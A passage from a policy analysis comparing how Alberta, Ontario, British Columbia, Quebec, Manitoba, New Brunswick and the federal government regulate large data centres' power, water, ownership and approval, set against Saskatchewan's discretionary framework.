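The bill has two large exceptions. Johnson and Farrell (2026) reported in *Alberta government proposes data centre buffer zone for homes, some farm land* that the water standard would not apply to gas plants that power data centres. A data centre could therefore meet the standard while its power plant used far more water than its computers. The bill would also exempt projects that already have development permits and are well underway, including Meta's. Alberta was considering 70 proposals when the government introduced the bill, according to Global News' *Alberta proposes data centre buffer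 zone near homes*, and the bill could still affect many of them.

### Ontario's Playbook

Ontario still offers data centres grid power, but an act passed in 2025 gave the provincial government the final decision on large connections. The Government of Ontario's *Data Centre Playbook* (2026), a draft released on 13 August, proposed two assessments to inform that decision.

In the system impact assessment, officials examine whether the grid can handle the connection, how the project would affect the rest of the system, and whether the company would cover the full cost. They also look at any plans to generate power on site. The strategic assessment then evaluates the project's value to the province, particularly when several projects compete for scarce electricity. It has three parts: economic development, data security and sovereignty, and benefits to communities.

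Ontario's draft says data centres should "preferably be Canadian-owned and operated", one of thirteen considerations in its strategic assessment. Others include apprenticeships, computing for small businesses and pressure on municipal services. "Preferably" makes it clear that a foreign-owned company can apply, which Saskatchewan has never stated. The preference also covers the operator, the company most exposed to foreign orders for data. The draft gives no weights for the considerations, so an American applicant could not tell how much its ownership would count against it.

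Ontario released the final Playbook on 30 November. *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more* (Freeman, 2026) reported that the Playbook's criteria apply to projects above 50 MW whose applications began on or after 3 June 2025. Forthcoming legislation is expected to let Stephen Lecce, the energy minister, approve connections with conditions. Companies can apply through a new online portal.

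The province also plans a separate electricity rate for data centres above 1 MW, with possible surcharges for new power stations and transmission lines. Lecce said the rate was designed to make data centres "pay the full cost of power", and that they would pay more than households and some industrial users.

Ontario's approach could be cheaper overall than Saskatchewan's because data centres would share the grid's spare power plants, but it exposes other customers to more financial risk. If Ontario builds a plant for a data centre that closes after ten years, someone has to pay for the remaining decades of the plant's life. Surcharges would protect the public only if they recovered that money early or the company had posted security.

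The Pembina Institute's *Ontario data centre framework points Canadian policy in a constructive direction* praised the final version of Ontario's framework for making environmental performance a factor in approvals, although the institute wanted more detail on how officials would assess it. The Canadian Shield Institute's *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* gave the wider strategy that Ontario released the same day only four out of ten for sovereignty. The strategy promises sovereign data centres for the public sector, but the institute found some of its measures too vague.

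### Putting a price on scarce power

Under an act known as Bill 31, British Columbia makes AI and data centre projects compete for a limited block of electricity from BC Hydro, the government-owned utility. Voice Online's *BC Hydro call for AI and data-centre projects will enable growth* (2026) gives the limit as 400 MW over the first two years. Bell's first phase would use three-quarters of that.

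BC Hydro's competition opened on 30 January 2026. Applicants go through screening and feasibility studies before they submit final bids, and BC Hydro planned to notify the winners in September. The utility scores bids on price and on their economic, community, environmental and data sovereignty benefits. Mines, sawmills, factories and gas export plants don't have to compete.

BC Hydro's bidding process is the closest existing model for the competitive bidding that Ben Beveridge proposed for Saskatchewan in Policy Options. The utility learns from the bids what companies will pay for its power, and the cap limits the damage if it misjudges demand. A contest decided mainly on price would favour the richest companies, many of which are American. The sovereignty score can offset that advantage, but only if BC Hydro gives it enough weight.

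Quebec relies more on government approval and high electricity rates. Since 2023, a data centre that draws more than 5 MW has needed a minister's authorization. BetaKit reports that the province's special tariff averages about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly double what other large customers pay. At that price, a 300 MW data centre running at full load would pay about $340 million a year, compared with about $208 million at SaskPower's standard rate.

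Google and an industry coalition are among those challenging the tariff in court and before the province's energy regulator. They argue that the government exceeded its authority when it directed the regulator to consider special prices for data centres. Saskatchewan's framework is harder to challenge because it sets no price and gives applicants few definite rules to cite.

### Manitoba's refusal and New Brunswick's test

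Manitoba has been the least welcoming province. In June 2026, Premier Wab Kinew announced that a large data centre in Île-des-Chênes, southeast of Winnipeg, would not go ahead. CKOM reported that the reasons were its size and energy needs. BetaKit also cited environmental concerns and the government's doubts about the economic benefits.

Kinew's cabinet can veto large projects case by case, and it used that power here. Manitoba's legislature also passed two acts this year that make data centres less attractive to build. One lets the utility, Manitoba Hydro, put them in a separate customer category and restrict their power use at peak times. The other allows charges up to double those for ordinary industrial customers. Kinew has said that smaller data centres are still welcome.

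New Brunswick released its policy on 19 November after a month of public consultation. Kervin (2026), in *New Brunswick to put proposed data centres through five-point test*, notes that it covers projects already under review as well as new ones. According to EconoTimes' *New Brunswick Sets Power and Community Standards for Data Centers* (2026), a company has to do the following:

- show that the project benefits the electricity system and its customers, and keeps service reliable;
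- demonstrate economic value, including investment, jobs and training;
- prove that the project is technically and financially sound;
- address its effects on emissions, air, water, land and local infrastructure;
- engage with communities and First Nations throughout, and support its commitments to them with binding agreements.

The last requirement goes further than anything Saskatchewan has published, including the terms of Bell's partnership with George Gordon First Nation.

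*New Brunswick’s new data centre policy allows communities to share opinions* (Morgan, 2026) quotes Jean-Claude D'Amours, the minister who presented the policy, as promising to "say no to projects that don't meet our requirements". But these requirements include few numbers. Nick Tsergas, who runs a campaign against data centres in the province, objected that they set no limit on size and questioned whether local opposition could stop a project. The government plans to let local governments judge whether a project suits their community and negotiate benefits. Neither the legal changes this requires nor the government's planned powers over electricity deals are in force yet.

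### Projects that began before the rules

The first large project to face New Brunswick's test is Spruce Lake, a 390 MW data centre in Saint John with its own gas-fired plant. Beacon, from Calgary, and VoltaGrid, from Texas, are developing it. *New Brunswick government must reveal plans for all AI data centres* (Ridder, 2026) reported that Megan Mitton, a Green member of the legislature, complained in October that the government was pursuing data centre proposals before finishing its policy. Brittney Senger made much the same complaint about the Bell campus in Saskatchewan, but New Brunswick finished its policy while Spruce Lake was still under review.

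Other provinces have set different cutoffs for which projects their rules cover. Ontario's criteria apply retroactively, going back almost 18 months. British Columbia exempts a project from its competition if the developer has already signed a study agreement for a transmission connection or paid a design deposit for a smaller connection.

A signed agreement or a permit is a sensible cutoff for exemptions, because a company has usually spent money relying on it. By that standard, Saskatchewan was right to exempt Bell's first phase. The way Bell got its 300 MW is harder to defend, because no other company had a published opportunity to compete for that power.

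### The federal principles

A week after Harrison's announcement, the federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, released Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles. Under these principles, companies should create lasting local benefits, pay the electricity costs they cause, limit their water use and environmental impact, be open about local effects, and bring strategic value to Canada.

Twenty-three companies endorsed the federal principles. The list in w.media's *Canada introduces national rules for data center development* includes Canadian companies such as Bell, Telus and Cohere, and foreign ones such as Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and France's OVHcloud. A foreign company can therefore commit to all the federal principles and still be at a disadvantage in Saskatchewan because of its ownership.

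The principles are voluntary, and BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework* notes that they have no binding definitions or penalties. They also create no new approvals. Blakes explains that Ottawa meant them to respect existing provincial, municipal and Indigenous processes and to give the country a common baseline. A federal permit for every data centre would have been difficult to introduce because the provinces control the main decisions about electricity and land.

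Stephen Legault of the advocacy group Environmental Defence also wanted regulation. In *Statement from Stephen Legault*, he warned that 30 proposed data centres in Alberta could double the province's electricity demand and add at least 24 million tonnes of emissions a year. That estimate assumes developers build all 30, which is unlikely, but voluntary principles would not stop them from doing so.

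The principles may still have some effect in Saskatchewan. Companies that sign them promise to report their freshwater use publicly. Bell has signed, so a rural council could cite that promise when asking for its figures. Ottawa could also make the principles a condition of federal support, including under its separate call for large sovereign data centres. In that call, ISED already favours projects that use Canadian partners and suppliers.

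### What is distinctive about Saskatchewan

No other province puts Canadian ownership first. BetaKit described Saskatchewan's ownership principle as "de facto closing the door" to many American technology companies, but that is true only for companies that want to own data centres. Both of Bell's tenants are American. A US order for data could apply to them as easily as to Meta in Alberta, so the provinces differ less on data protection than their policies suggest, though Saskatchewan has the advantage that a Canadian company controls the site.

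Saskatchewan's power rule is unusual mainly for its bluntness. Alberta also favours companies with their own generation, but it offers a temporary grid supply and specifies who loses power first in a shortage, neither of which Saskatchewan has announced. Even a Canadian company with a good project might therefore choose Alberta if it had to wait three years for turbines.

Most of the other governments also cover environmental effects and local consultation, but none of the framework's six principles deals with environmental effects or requires a company to consult the people who live near a site. An official comparing two gas-powered projects therefore has no principle that favours the cleaner one. Saskatchewan leaves environmental effects and consultation to its assessment law and local councils, while Ontario and New Brunswick have made them part of the province's own decision.

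### Discretion and published rules

Saskatchewan's government can defend its short framework as faster. Construction of Bell's first phase began about a month after its announcement. Alberta released its data centre strategy in December 2024 but did not issue the regulation until June 2026, and AESO still had to write detailed rules under it. A province that spends two years on consultation may lose companies that are in a hurry to install chips.

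Discretion also lets officials respond to a project's unusual features. Companies may design projects to stay below a fixed threshold. Under Alberta's 75 MW threshold, for example, a developer might split a 140 MW campus into two 70 MW data centres. Alberta anticipated this and gave AESO discretion to lower the threshold and to count neighbouring sites as one.

The main argument for published rules is that companies can plan around them. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, said in The Canadian Press' *New Brunswick latest province with new rules for proposed data centre projects* (2026) that clear rules attract investment because "you've removed the regulatory risk". Without them, he said, a province might change its requirements halfway through a project. Huber told CTV News (2026) that making Saskatchewan's process public should also reassure ratepayers, although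 the province has so far published little of it.

Rules also make it easier to check whether a government treats applicants equally. If two Canadian companies propose similar gas plants and only one gets approval, the other can compare its application against a published standard. The company that failed to get power in Moose Jaw had no such standard.

Daley overstates the certainty that rules provide. Ontario's August proposal would have left existing data centres on their current electricity rates, but the version announced in November puts them in the new rate class. Alberta introduced Bill 42 only five months after its regulation. Still, both governments announced these changes before they took effect, and Alberta's bill protects projects well underway. A company in Saskatchewan might learn of a change in interpretation only when officials reject its application.

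Discretion suited Saskatchewan better when it was negotiating with one large customer than it does now that it has more than 30 applications to compare. The own-power principle also makes predictability matter more, because a 300 MW applicant may have to commit about $2 billion to a gas plant. Its lenders will want to know beforehand whether 60% Canadian ownership is enough and whether the plant can be on another site. The province could answer both questions in a page and still let officials weigh jobs, partners and experience case by case. Ontario has similarly published criteria but left the final decision to a minister.
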